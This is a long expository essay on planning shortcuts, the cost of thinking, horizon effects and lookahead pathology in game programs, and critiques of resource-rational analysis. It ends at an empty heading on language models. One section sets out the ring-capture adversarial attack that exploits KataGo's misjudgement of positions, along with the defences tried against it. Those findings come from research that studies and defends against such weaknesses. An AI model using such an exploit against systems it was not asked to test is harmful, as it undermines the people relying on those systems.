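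Players took longer over moves with a larger benefit at all 11 of the site's standard time limits. In games where each player had ten minutes, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The correlation was higher among better players, but it was weak for everyone, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within a single game.

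A player can't know the benefit of deeper search before doing it, so the researchers also calculated an *expected* benefit from how uncertain each move's value was. Suppose two moves look worth 0.50 and 0.48 at first glance. If deeper search could shift each estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected benefit of searching is about 0.05. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, the expected benefit is close to zero. Players thought longer when the expected benefit was high, even in positions where deeper search turned out not to change the move. This measure still relies on some information players wouldn't have, because the researchers set the uncertainty by how far the deep search moved each estimate.

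With so many games, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it has more than one possible explanation. Someone who kept thinking until one move looked clearly best would also take longer over complicated positions, without weighing the benefit of more thought against the time it takes. Russek and colleagues claim only that players' behaviour approximates the result of this weighing, not that players do it consciously. To show that players think for the right length of time, researchers would need to compare how much another second of thought would improve this move with how much losing that second would hurt later ones. More thinking time also doesn't always help. In four-in-a-row, people with more time searched deeper but played no better.

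### A month's income for the right answer

In chess and the two-step task, people know how to make use of extra thought. The results are very different when they don't. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on four kinds of problem that people often get wrong:

- **Base rates.** One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because 0.8% of all women are true positives and 9.5% are false ones. Most people guess far too high.
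- **Checking a rule.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. To test the rule that every even card is green on the back, people should turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many turn over the green one.
- **Tempting answers.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but 10 comes to mind first.
- **Anchoring.** People estimate a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, after comparing it with an arbitrary number. Their estimates drift towards that number.

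The base-rate and rule problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one, bringing the total to six tasks. Everyone first answered two questions for no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either 130 shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

The small bonus had almost no effect on how long people took. The large one made them take about 40% longer, so they evidently believed it was real and tried harder. But in five of the six tasks, the study detected no improvement in performance with the large bonus over the small one. In the sixth, which used problems like the bat-and-ball question, scores improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with a month's income at stake, people got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

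The study was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 percentage points in some tasks, but in others it could rule out only improvements of more than 18 points, so moderate gains are still possible. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 forecasters, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. The forecasters expected larger gains than the study found. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

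Earlier experiments with smaller payments had similar results. Enke and colleagues quote a 1999 survey by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, who wrote that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives." Stakes seem to matter more in games against other people, where higher payments often bring players' choices closer to the game-theoretic solution.

### Which mistakes can a cost of thinking explain?

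The effort of thinking best explains the mistakes people make by stopping too soon. Someone who relies on habit in the redesigned two-step task, or plays the first chess move that looks good, knows how to do better but saves effort by not doing so. These mistakes should become rarer as the stakes rise, and they seem to. The bat-and-ball problem probably belongs here too, because the tempting answer is easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs 110 cents, and the total is 120 cents instead of 110.

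The theory doesn't explain well the mistakes that people make because they don't know the right method. Someone who doesn't know how to combine the 1% with the test's error rates can think for another five minutes and still get the wrong answer. Defenders of the theory could correctly reply that thinking has little value for such a person, but then they need to explain why people took 40% longer. Perhaps people couldn't tell in advance that the effort would be wasted. In the two-step task they had feedback after every round and could learn how much they gained by planning, while the students in Nairobi had only two paid questions. But feedback isn't always enough, since most people in He and Lieder's clicking task never found the best strategy in 120 problems.

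The way people see a problem can matter much more than how hard they try. The intuitive version of the card problem asks which of four drinkers in a bar someone should check to enforce a minimum age of 18. The drinkers are a person with a beer, a person with a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. The logic is the same as with the numbered cards, but 57% of answers were right instead of 14%. A hundredfold increase in pay had a much smaller effect. The bar story may make the right answer easier to find. A theory based on mental effort could allow for that, but it would still need to predict which descriptions make a problem easier.

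Pruning is harder to classify. In the six-box maze, people kept dropping branches after large losses even when this lost them points. They might do this to save the effort of looking further, or by reflex. Varying the stakes could help distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier example, where a branch starts with a loss of 140, one more step of thinking was worth about 0.4 points, less than the 1 point deducted for it, so the agent pruned. If every gain and loss were five times larger and the deduction stayed the same, that step would be worth about 2 points and the agent should keep going. People who prune to save effort should prune less when the stakes are higher, while people who prune by reflex should prune as much as before, or even more because the losses feel worse.

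## What mistakes follow from not looking far enough ahead?

A planner that stops searching after a few steps has to choose as if nothing important happens after them. It may make one sacrifice after another to postpone a loss it can't avoid, or drop a plan it has just made. Chess programmers were among the first to study these mistakes, because any decent player could see their programs making them.

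### Pushing a loss out of sight

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this problem the horizon effect. The best programs of the time looked about five plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and then scored the resulting positions with a function that mostly counted pieces. Anything the function couldn't detect in those positions didn't affect the program's choice. A program could therefore improve its score by delaying a loss until just beyond the last move it searched.

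Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example in which Black's advancing pawns are about to trap a bishop that White can't save. A program that searches three plies ahead first tests retreating the bishop and finds that Black's pawn advance wins it. The program then tests pushing one of White's pawns. Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the search ends there. Black has no immediate capture that wins the bishop, so the program counts the bishop as safe and gives up the pawn, but Black's pawn then advances anyway and White loses the bishop too.

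The program would next give up a rook for one of Black's bishops, which again delays the loss of White's bishop. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a rook 5. Giving up the pawn loses 1 point and trading the rook for a bishop loses 2, so each looks better than losing 3. But White still loses the bishop, for a total of 6 points instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

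A short search can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn that is close to becoming a queen. A program searching three plies ahead pushes the pawn at once, which lets Black give up a knight to stop it. White is then ahead but has to win with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Two bishop moves would have prepared the way for a new queen without allowing the knight sacrifice, but that gain was beyond the program's three-ply search.

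### A debt that falls due later

A simple game shows how much an agent can lose by not looking far enough ahead. On each of ten turns, the agent can end the game and lose 5 points, or continue and lose 1 point. If it never ends the game, it loses another 5 points on turn 11. The best plan is to end the game immediately and lose 5 points, because continuing through all ten turns loses 15.

Suppose the agent counts only the costs of the current turn and the next three.

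| Turn | Turns counted | Cost of continuing | Cost of ending now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 5 | Continue |
| 7 | 7 to 10 | 4 | 5 | Continue |
| 8 | 8 to 11 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 | End |

The agent loses 1 seven times and then 5, for a total of 12. An agent that counts six turns compares a loss of 6 with a loss of 5 and ends the game at the start.

The four-turn agent also abandons its own plan, which is the time inconsistency described in the first section. On turns 5, 6 and 7, it plans to continue on turn 8, but on turn 8 it ends the game. The final payment was in the rules from the beginning, and the only change is that the agent's window now includes turn 11.

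The agent could avoid the mistake without looking any further ahead. If its evaluation function assigned a penalty of 5 to an unfinished game, continuing for even one turn would bring the total penalty to 1 + 5 = 6, and the agent would end the game immediately. A good estimate of what lies beyond the cutoff can therefore substitute for a deeper search.

### What chess programmers did about it

A chess program that stops searching right after its queen takes a rook may not detect that the opponent can take the queen. The standard remedy is quiescence search, which continues the search in unstable positions, usually by following captures until the position settles, and only then applies the evaluation function.

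This prevents the crudest errors, but the program in the bishop example was already following captures and still failed, because the pawn move that traps the bishop isn't a capture. Programmers can add other kinds of threatening move to the quiescence search, but each addition makes the tree larger again.

Chess programs can also search selected lines further. Two early programs searched a newly preferred line two plies deeper to check that its advantage lasted. In the bishop example, this reveals that Black can still advance the pawn. But this method can still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon further away was not an adequate solution. Many programs also look further after a check, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 called the horizon effect "an unresolved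 defect of chess programs."

A chess program can search deeper in the same time if it discards some moves without examining them. Marsland's survey, *Computer Chess and Search*, describes a program called Blitz that did this in every position. The time it saved often wasn't worth the risk of discarding a good move, and its developers dropped the method once they had a faster computer.

Berliner wanted to build more chess knowledge into programs so that they could search less. His program, CAPS-II, identified threats and searched for moves that dealt with them. It considered only 1.5 to 3 continuations per position and regularly reached ten plies. Knowledge helps only when it covers the feature that matters in the position. CAPS-II solved some long tactical problems, but it missed some short ones that an exhaustive search would have caught, and it didn't play whole games well.

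Modern chess programs combine these remedies with much deeper searches and play far better than any person. Their searches still have a horizon, but human opponents can rarely look further ahead.

### When looking further makes play worse

Deeper search nearly always leads to better moves in chess, but in the early 1980s researchers found games in which it consistently made play worse. This effect is now called lookahead pathology.

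*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) studies a game played on a grid in which each square is a win for one of the two players. One player cuts the board into vertical strips of equal width and keeps one strip. The other cuts that strip into horizontal strips and keeps one. They alternate until one square is left, and that square decides the winner. The evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares that are wins for the player.

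In one version of the game, Nau filled each square independently of the others. In the other, positions close together in the game tree tended to be similarly strong, as they are in chess. With seven moves left, a program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the program chose correctly, based on 3,200 simulated games for each setting.

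| Search depth | Independent squares, 2 strips | Independent squares, 5 strips | Related squares, 5 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With five strips and independent squares, searching deeper made the program's choices more like guesses, until the search reached almost to the end of the game.

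The reason is that choosing the best or worst of many unreliable estimates can wipe out the information in them. Suppose an evaluation function gives each position the top score half the time, more or less at random. If a player can choose among five such positions, at least one has the top score with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. One level up, the opponent picks the worst of five such positions, and all five have the top score 85% of the time. After two more levels, the probability is above 99.9%. Nearly every move now has the top score, so the program has to pick among them at random. Nau proved that this happens whenever there are enough moves and the evaluation function's scores don't depend too heavily on one another.

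According to Nau, Judea Pearl found that in one class of games, the evaluation error had to fall by more than half with each additional level to avoid the pathology. Pearl also showed that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early, because the program then has some exact results. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, found the same in an experiment. A program that could recognize wins only at the bottom of the tree played worse with deeper search, while one that recognized them at various levels did not.

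In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought these explanations together. According to a summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), they concluded that pathology is worst when players have many moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. They found it in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah, but it wasn't widespread in real games.

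Nguyen and Ramanujan studied a newer method, Monte Carlo tree search. It adds one position to the tree at a time, returns most often to moves that have done well, and averages the results. In their artificial games, when any wrong move turned a won game into a lost one, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. When a wrong move did so only half the time, the problem almost disappeared. Chess has many unforgiving positions, but Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't test whether more search makes the method worse at chess.

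*Thinking Too Much* describes the same problem outside games with opponents, as a practical difficulty for programs that find routes across a map.

These results are consistent with the theory of resource-rational planning. In that theory, more thinking never makes the expected choice worse, leaving aside the time and computation it uses, as long as the agent knows how reliable its estimates are. The programs in Nau's study treated rough guesses as exact values. When Nau instead had a program treat them as probabilities of winning, the pathology disappeared, although in a tournament this program won only slightly more games than the standard one.

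### Do people reason back from the end?

In a game with a known ending, players can use backward induction. They work out what the last player will do, then what the player before will do, expecting that, and so on back to the first move. People often don't do this, but it is hard to tell whether they failed to look ahead or had other reasons for their choices.

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) tracked where players looked as they bargained in pairs over $5. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the sum shrank to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player rejected that, the sum shrank to $1.25 and the first player made a final offer. The sums were hidden in boxes on a screen, and a box opened only when the player moved the cursor to it, much as in the clicking task described earlier.

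Suppose both players care only about money. In the last round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, so in the second round the second player has to offer about $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25. An offer of about $1.25 should therefore be enough in the first round. But people offered a little over $2 on average. They spent most of their time looking at the first sum, and sometimes never opened the boxes for later rounds.

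A generous offer could also reflect a sense of fairness or a fear of rejection. The researchers therefore had people bargain with computer players and told them that the computers were programmed only to maximize their own earnings. Offers fell but stayed well above $1.25. After a short lesson in backward induction, people looked at the later rounds more, and their offers to the computers came close to $1.25. This is strong evidence that limited foresight explains part of the gap, since the lesson didn't change what people stood to gain. It also shows that people can reason this way once taught.

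The evidence from the centipede game is weaker. Two players take turns to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles both piles. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used these payoffs in one version:

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes on move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
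| Second player takes on move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes on move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes on move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On the last move, the second player gets $3.20 by taking but only $1.60 by passing, and so should take. The first player should therefore take on move 3, the second on move 2, and the first on move 1. But across several versions of the game, only 37 of 662 games ended on the first move.

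Passing can be sensible even for someone who sees all this. If both players pass, the first player can take $1.60 on the next move. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the second player has more than a one in seven chance of passing, and in the experiment the chance was much higher. So players who pass may be accurately predicting what other people will do. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) tested this in *Checkmate* by giving chess players both the centipede game and a counting race that players can win only by reasoning back from the end. Players who were good at the race were no more likely to take the money early in the centipede game.

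*Limited Horizon Forecasts in Repeated Alternate Games* (Jehiel, 1995) models players who look only a certain number of moves ahead but correctly predict everything up to that point, including their own moves, because they have learned from experience. In the ten-turn payment game, such an agent pays 5 at the start, even if it looks only one turn beyond the current one. On turn 10, it can see the final debt and ends the game. On turn 9, it expects to end the game on the next turn, so it compares paying 5 now with paying 1 + 5 = 6 and ends the game now. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn. The four-turn agent lost 12 partly because it wrongly expected to keep continuing.

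Limited foresight doesn't always make people worse off. Jehiel showed in 2001 that it can lead players to cooperate where players with unlimited foresight might not.

### When an opponent knows where the search stops

An opponent can exploit a cutoff if they know roughly where it is and can place a loss beyond it. Suppose a lender runs the payment game. An agent with a four-turn window will put off a debt of 5 as long as four fees add up to less than 5, so the lender can charge nearly 1.25 per turn. The agent's loss also grows with the length of the game. With a fee of 1 and a hundred turns instead of ten, the agent pays 97 fees and then the debt, for a total of 102.

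A somewhat longer window gives only limited protection. The agent that counts six turns refuses a fee of 1 per turn but accepts one of 0.80, because 6 × 0.80 = 4.80, which is less than the debt of 5. In the ten-turn game it then pays five fees and the debt, a total of 9.

It helps more to choose a window of four or six turns at random on each turn. If the fee is 1, the agent then has at least a 50% chance of ending the game each time, and its average loss is about 6, compared with 12 for an agent that always uses a four-turn window. But the lender could respond by lowering the fee to 0.80, which the agent would accept with either window. A reliable estimate of the debt would protect the agent against both fees.

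Human chess players used to exploit programs in a similar way. They avoided sharp exchanges, which computers calculate well, and built up slow advantages whose effects came more moves ahead than the programs could search.

### A blind spot in Go programs

A Go program can search deeply and still lose if it misjudges the positions it finds. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

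This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Otherwise it plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. It won 82% when KataGo searched a million positions, and still won 72% at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

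For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. This looks like a horizon effect, but a lack of depth can't be the whole explanation, and the network seems to misjudge rings of stones. The attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that KataGo's estimate could stay high many moves after its position was beyond saving, and a search of ten million positions should have been more than enough to find the capture.

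The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of later work, suggested that the network may give the dangerous moves such low values that the search rarely examines them. If so, extra computation goes mostly to the wrong branches.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The table shows the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

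| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three adversaries used some version of the ring attack. The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Searching more also helped against some of the adversaries. One of them won 81% of its games against the program that had been through nine rounds of training when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only about 4% when the program searched 4,096. More search made up for most of the weakness in evaluation against that attack, but not against those in the table.

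The weakness may still exist. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat top programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is a player's untested opinion, but people have beaten top programs before. One of Wang's coauthors, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

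Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to explain to novices how to defend against the attack, even though novices search far fewer positions than KataGo.

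## Is "near-optimal given the costs" a real explanation?

Calling a shortcut near-optimal explains it only if researchers can work out the cost of thinking separately from the choices they are trying to explain, then use that cost to predict what people will do in a new situation. The clicking experiments come closest to this. In most other planning studies, researchers either estimated the cost from those same choices or didn't measure it at all.

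### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

In the three-press button game, someone who presses right every time loses 110 points. A theorist could still call this optimal by assuming that considering any other sequence takes effort worth 500 points. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus raise this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They argue that the theory, taken to its limit, is meaningless because "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is."

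The same thing can happen with milder assumptions. In the earlier pruning example, where a hidden reward of +15 or −15 follows a known loss, an agent that loses c points by looking should prune when the known loss is more than 15 − 2c. Pruning after losses above 9 is optimal if c is 3, and pruning after losses above 5 is optimal if c is 5. Every threshold from 0 to 15 is optimal for some value of c, so observing a person's threshold doesn't test the theory.

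In another commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers assume a different limit for each ability, such as time for decisions and storage for memory. They warn that this invites "just-so" theorizing and propose a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that time and memory really are different limits. That seems right, but having several limits gives researchers more to choose from, so they need to measure each one.

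Lieder and Griffiths argue that this is possible, because mental speed and memory capacity are real properties of the brain. They acknowledge that both are hard to measure and that researchers often have to estimate them by fitting models to behaviour. Their reply shows that the theory is testable in principle, but it doesn't support any model whose costs nobody has measured.

Researchers can also choose which environment a strategy is supposed to suit. Davis and Marcus point to people who drive drunk, die while taking selfies or forget to pull the ripcord on a parachute. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a good strategy only has to do well on average. Suppose a rule saves 1 point of effort on each of 100 decisions and loses 50 points on one of them. The rule still gains 50 points overall, so it is worth using despite the one bad decision. But this defence works only if we know how often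 the bad case comes up. Pruning might likewise be sensible if large losses in everyday life rarely lead to larger gains, but that is a guess until someone measures how often they do.

"Near-optimal" also needs a point of comparison. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked how close behaviour must come to the optimum before it counts as rational. In the eye-tracking experiment, always taking the larger immediate reward would have earned almost as much as people did, so their scores are less impressive than they look.

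### What would a strict test look like?

A strict test is to measure the cost in one environment and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose someone prunes after losses above 9 in the example above, which implies a cost of 3. If the hidden reward changes to +30 or −30, the theory predicts a new threshold of 30 − 2 × 3 = 24. Someone who can't bear to look past a loss of more than 9 will keep the threshold at 9, and someone who prunes when the loss exceeds 60% of the possible gain will move to 18.

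The clicking experiments did part of this, because the researchers set the price of a click and then changed where the large rewards were. But that price isn't a measure of the mental effort of thinking, and the preference for planning forwards was added to the model later.

Models of this kind also make predictions that can fail, so they are not compatible with every possible result. In one type of experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, taking as long as they like over each judgment. Researchers have calculated how much evidence people should collect to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect too much, whereas in the clicking task they tend to stop too early. A defender could explain both results by assuming that people dislike errors in one task and effort in the other, but would need independent evidence for each assumption.

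The form of the limit matters too. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford note in their commentary that some models give the mind a fixed amount of some resource, while others let it use more at an increasing cost. If every decision became five times as valuable, someone with a fixed amount couldn't plan more overall, but someone who could use more would. The two-step experiment on stakes doesn't settle which kind of model is right, because the stakes changed from round to round and people with a fixed amount could have saved their effort for the valuable rounds.

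Cvetomir Dimov, another commentator, suggests taking the limits from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that has been applied to hundreds of tasks. Researchers would then not choose new limits for each experiment, although Dimov admits that the model is far from complete. Children offer another test, because their memory and attention are still developing. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds combine what they see with what they have learned as well as adults do when the task is simple enough. This suggests that children fail at harder versions because of limited resources rather than a poor method.

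Replying to their critics, Lieder and Griffiths said that even successful models can't prove people are resource-rational. They were less cautious in their original article, where they described people's decision mechanisms as "surprisingly resource-rational." I think the objection about flexibility seriously weakens that bolder claim, though not the method, at least until more studies measure the costs first.

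### Does deciding how to think lead to an infinite regress?

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage noticed that, under expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should first compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Trying to fix this by including the cost of computing in the decision leads to an infinite regress, because working out whether the computation is worthwhile also takes thought, as does working out how long to spend on that question, and so on.

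People may choose imperfect actions because better ones take too much effort to find. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why those same people would choose perfect decision procedures. Suppose someone can take $100 or a mystery prize, worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They could choose at once, test the number on a computer, or first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option leaves them uncertain whether to use it, which creates further options for resolving that uncertainty.

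Lipman proved that if a theorist keeps adding options in this way, continuing beyond every finite stage, the list eventually stops growing. It then contains every way of choosing among its own members, so the theorist can assume that the person picks whichever option seems best without working through the sequence.

The proof shows that a theory of optimal thinking needn't contradict itself. It doesn't show that people think well, because it takes their perceptions as given, even if they are badly wrong. Someone who misjudges every option and picks the one that looks best still fits the model. Thorstad (2022) adds in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* that each further level takes more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit, so very long sequences of levels have little to do with the decisions people face.

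Lieder and Griffiths favour a more practical reply, that people get their strategies from evolution and learning, not calculation. This stops the regress, but it makes the theory depend on how well evolution and learning work. People learn best when they face similar problems many times and quickly find out how they did. Someone saving for retirement gets one attempt and waits decades for the result. Even with plenty of practice, most people in He and Lieder's experiment did not find the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths accept that their approach is hard to apply to new environments and rare situations.

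Others reply that the theory describes only behaviour. An expert billiards player plays as if solving equations, and perhaps people plan as if they were weighing whether more thought was worth the effort. This reply also stops the regress, but it gives up the main aim of resource-rational analysis, which is to discover the mental processes behind behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths say that, at worst, their approach might only provide "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations." The process also matters for prediction, because a reflex and a calculation could produce the same pruning in one maze and different pruning in the next.

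A sensible strategy can produce bad choices. Thorstad imagines someone who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, has at least three stars, includes breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. This person might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. Thorstad argues that we should judge the action, the strategy and the choice of strategy separately. By that standard, avoiding a small loss that leads to a much larger gain wouldn't be a good choice just because pruning saves effort on average.

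### Is the best strategy too hard to find?

Finding the best strategy can be as hard as finding the best plan. Suppose each available strategy is to carry out one particular plan without further thought, and all the strategies take the same effort. The best strategy is then to carry out the best plan, so any method that could always find the best strategy could also solve every planning problem. Finding the best strategy is usually even harder, because a strategy has to work well across many problems.

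The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, the philosopher Patricia Rich and their colleagues have argued that appealing to evolution or learning doesn't remove this difficulty. They proved that fitting a set of simple heuristics to an environment is intractable in general. Their argument therefore applies to any theory on which people have well-adapted heuristics, whether or not those heuristics are supposed to be optimal.

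The proofs assume that P ≠ NP, or something similar, and that the method must work for every environment the formal problem allows. They don't rule out fast methods for environments with helpful structure, such as few relevant features.

Finding an approximately optimal plan is also intractable in general. Suppose a plan earns 1 point if it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. A planner that guarantees even 1% of the best possible reward must then find a successful plan whenever one exists. Bylander showed that just deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. Van Rooij and her colleagues have made the same point about models in which the mind approximates ideal reasoning about probabilities, since this kind of approximation is also intractable in general.

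Learning can still succeed if it doesn't need a guarantee. Someone who tries 300 strategies at random has a 95% chance of finding one in the top 1%, however many strategies exist, as long as they can tell which worked best. That would be good enough in some environments, but if only one strategy in a trillion reaches the goal, nearly all of the top 1% fail.

These results show that we can't assume evolution or learning has found a near-optimal strategy, though they don't show that people plan badly. Researchers have to check each case. They can do this for small tasks like the clicking game, where a computer can find the optimum, but not for everyday life, where nobody can calculate it.

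### What do the rival theories predict?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies the term to theories that weaken the ideal of perfect rationality and to theories that reject it. Resource-rational analysis keeps the idea of an optimum, but ecological rationality, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has done most to develop, rejects optimization as the standard. On this view, a heuristic is rational if it suits the environment where people use it, and ignoring information can improve a decision even when the information takes no effort to get or use.

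For example, suppose someone needs to estimate the value of an unfamiliar route. Routes in the area typically differ from their average value by about 10 points, and the only available report on this route is typically off by about 50. Trusting the report gives an average squared error of 50² = 2,500, while ignoring it and assuming the route is average gives 10² = 100. The best weighting of the two gives 96, but finding it requires knowing how unreliable the report is. Weighting them equally gives 650. Ignoring the report is therefore a good rule for anyone who can't judge its reliability. The game programs that played worse when they searched deeper had a similar flaw, because they treated rough guesses as exact.

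This correction is useful, but it conflicts less with resource-rational analysis than it may seem to. Lieder and Griffiths regard their theory as an unusual version of ecological rationality, and a resource-rational agent that knew little about its environment would also favour simple rules.

Some researchers see heuristics as by-products of how the brain works. Marcus argues that they are accidents of evolutionary history, and the theory that pruning is a Pavlovian reflex is a similar view. In *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, Haas and Klein (2020) argue that Lieder and Griffiths' method overlooks competition between mental processes for the same resources. If they are right, a way of planning that looks poor when researchers study it alone might make sense for a mind that also needs those resources for other processes.

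It is also possible that people simply repeat whatever has been rewarded. The theories make different predictions about how pruning should respond to changes in a task:

| Theory | If thinking takes more effort | If large gains start to follow large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-rational analysis | People prune more | People prune less, by an amount that researchers can calculate |
| Ecological rationality | Little change, unless a different rule now works better | People switch to a rule that suits the new pattern |
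| By-product of brain mechanisms | Little change | People keep pruning |
| Learning from reward | People prune more once they have found that it pays | People prune less if they discover the gains, which pruning makes less likely |

The predictions of resource-rational analysis and learning from reward overlap, because Lieder and Griffiths think people learn many of their strategies. The theories differ mainly about where learning ends up, since people who learn only by repeating what has worked can get stuck with a poor strategy. The evidence so far doesn't favour one theory for every shortcut. The way people respond to stakes and to the location of rewards fits resource-rational analysis better than it fits a fixed by-product, while pruning in the six-box maze looks more like a reflex.

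### Which shortcuts adapt?

In this table, "adapts" means that when a shortcut's costs or benefits change, people adjust their use of it in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount.

| Shortcut | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only a few steps ahead | Adapts | People look less far when time is short and far enough to solve each gem puzzle, but may look further than they need to |
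| Relying on habit | Adapts | People plan more at higher stakes in a task where planning pays |
| Stopping at a good enough plan | Adapts | People search more when the possible rewards vary more, but give too little weight to how far the best plan is ahead |
| Searching promising branches first | Adapts | People change their search order when they know the large rewards have moved |
| Planning forwards from the start | Adapts | People start at the end when the large rewards are there, but otherwise prefer to plan forwards even when it has no advantage |
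| Pruning after large losses | Persists when costly | People lost points by pruning in the six-box maze, but pruned little or not at all in some other tasks |
| Ignoring unlikely outcomes | Untested | People did this whether jumps were reliable or not, but it never reduced their rewards by much |
| Planning by subgoals | Untested | People choose subgoals that reduce search, but the main experiments didn't vary the cost of searching |
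| Reusing stored sequences | Untested | People repeat sequences that worked before, but it is unclear whether they stop when this becomes costly |
| Leaving details off a mental map | Untested | People remember the obstacles that matter most, but the experiments didn't vary the effort of remembering them |

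## How do language models perform on planning tests made for people?

Language models now solve many of the planning problems they failed to solve a few years ago, but their scores don't show that they plan as people do. In a board game where people seem to look several moves ahead, models mostly chose a move by judging the position right after it, even when they had written out longer lines of play. On long puzzles, they often use a method that works but make a mistake in carrying it out.

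### Why these tests can mislead

Psychologists can usually find out whether a person has seen a puzzle before. This is harder with a language model, which has trained on much of the internet, where famous puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi appear with their solutions. Changing the names in a problem only partly solves this. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every meaningful word in a set of planning problems with random letters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still often recognized Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from its structure.

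Converting a test to text can also make it easier or harder. Volunteers in the six-box maze had to memorize the connections, while a model can have the whole map available in its prompt at every step. But a person sees a game board at a glance, and a model may have to reconstruct it from a string such as "1WBB5/2BW1W3/1W1BW4/9".

A model can also reach a right answer without searching. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into specified new stacks, moving one block at a time. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the new stacks from the bottom up. This always works and never moves a block more than twice, though it can take more moves than necessary. A model that knows this method can solve a problem with hundreds of blocks without looking ahead.

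### Early tests and current models

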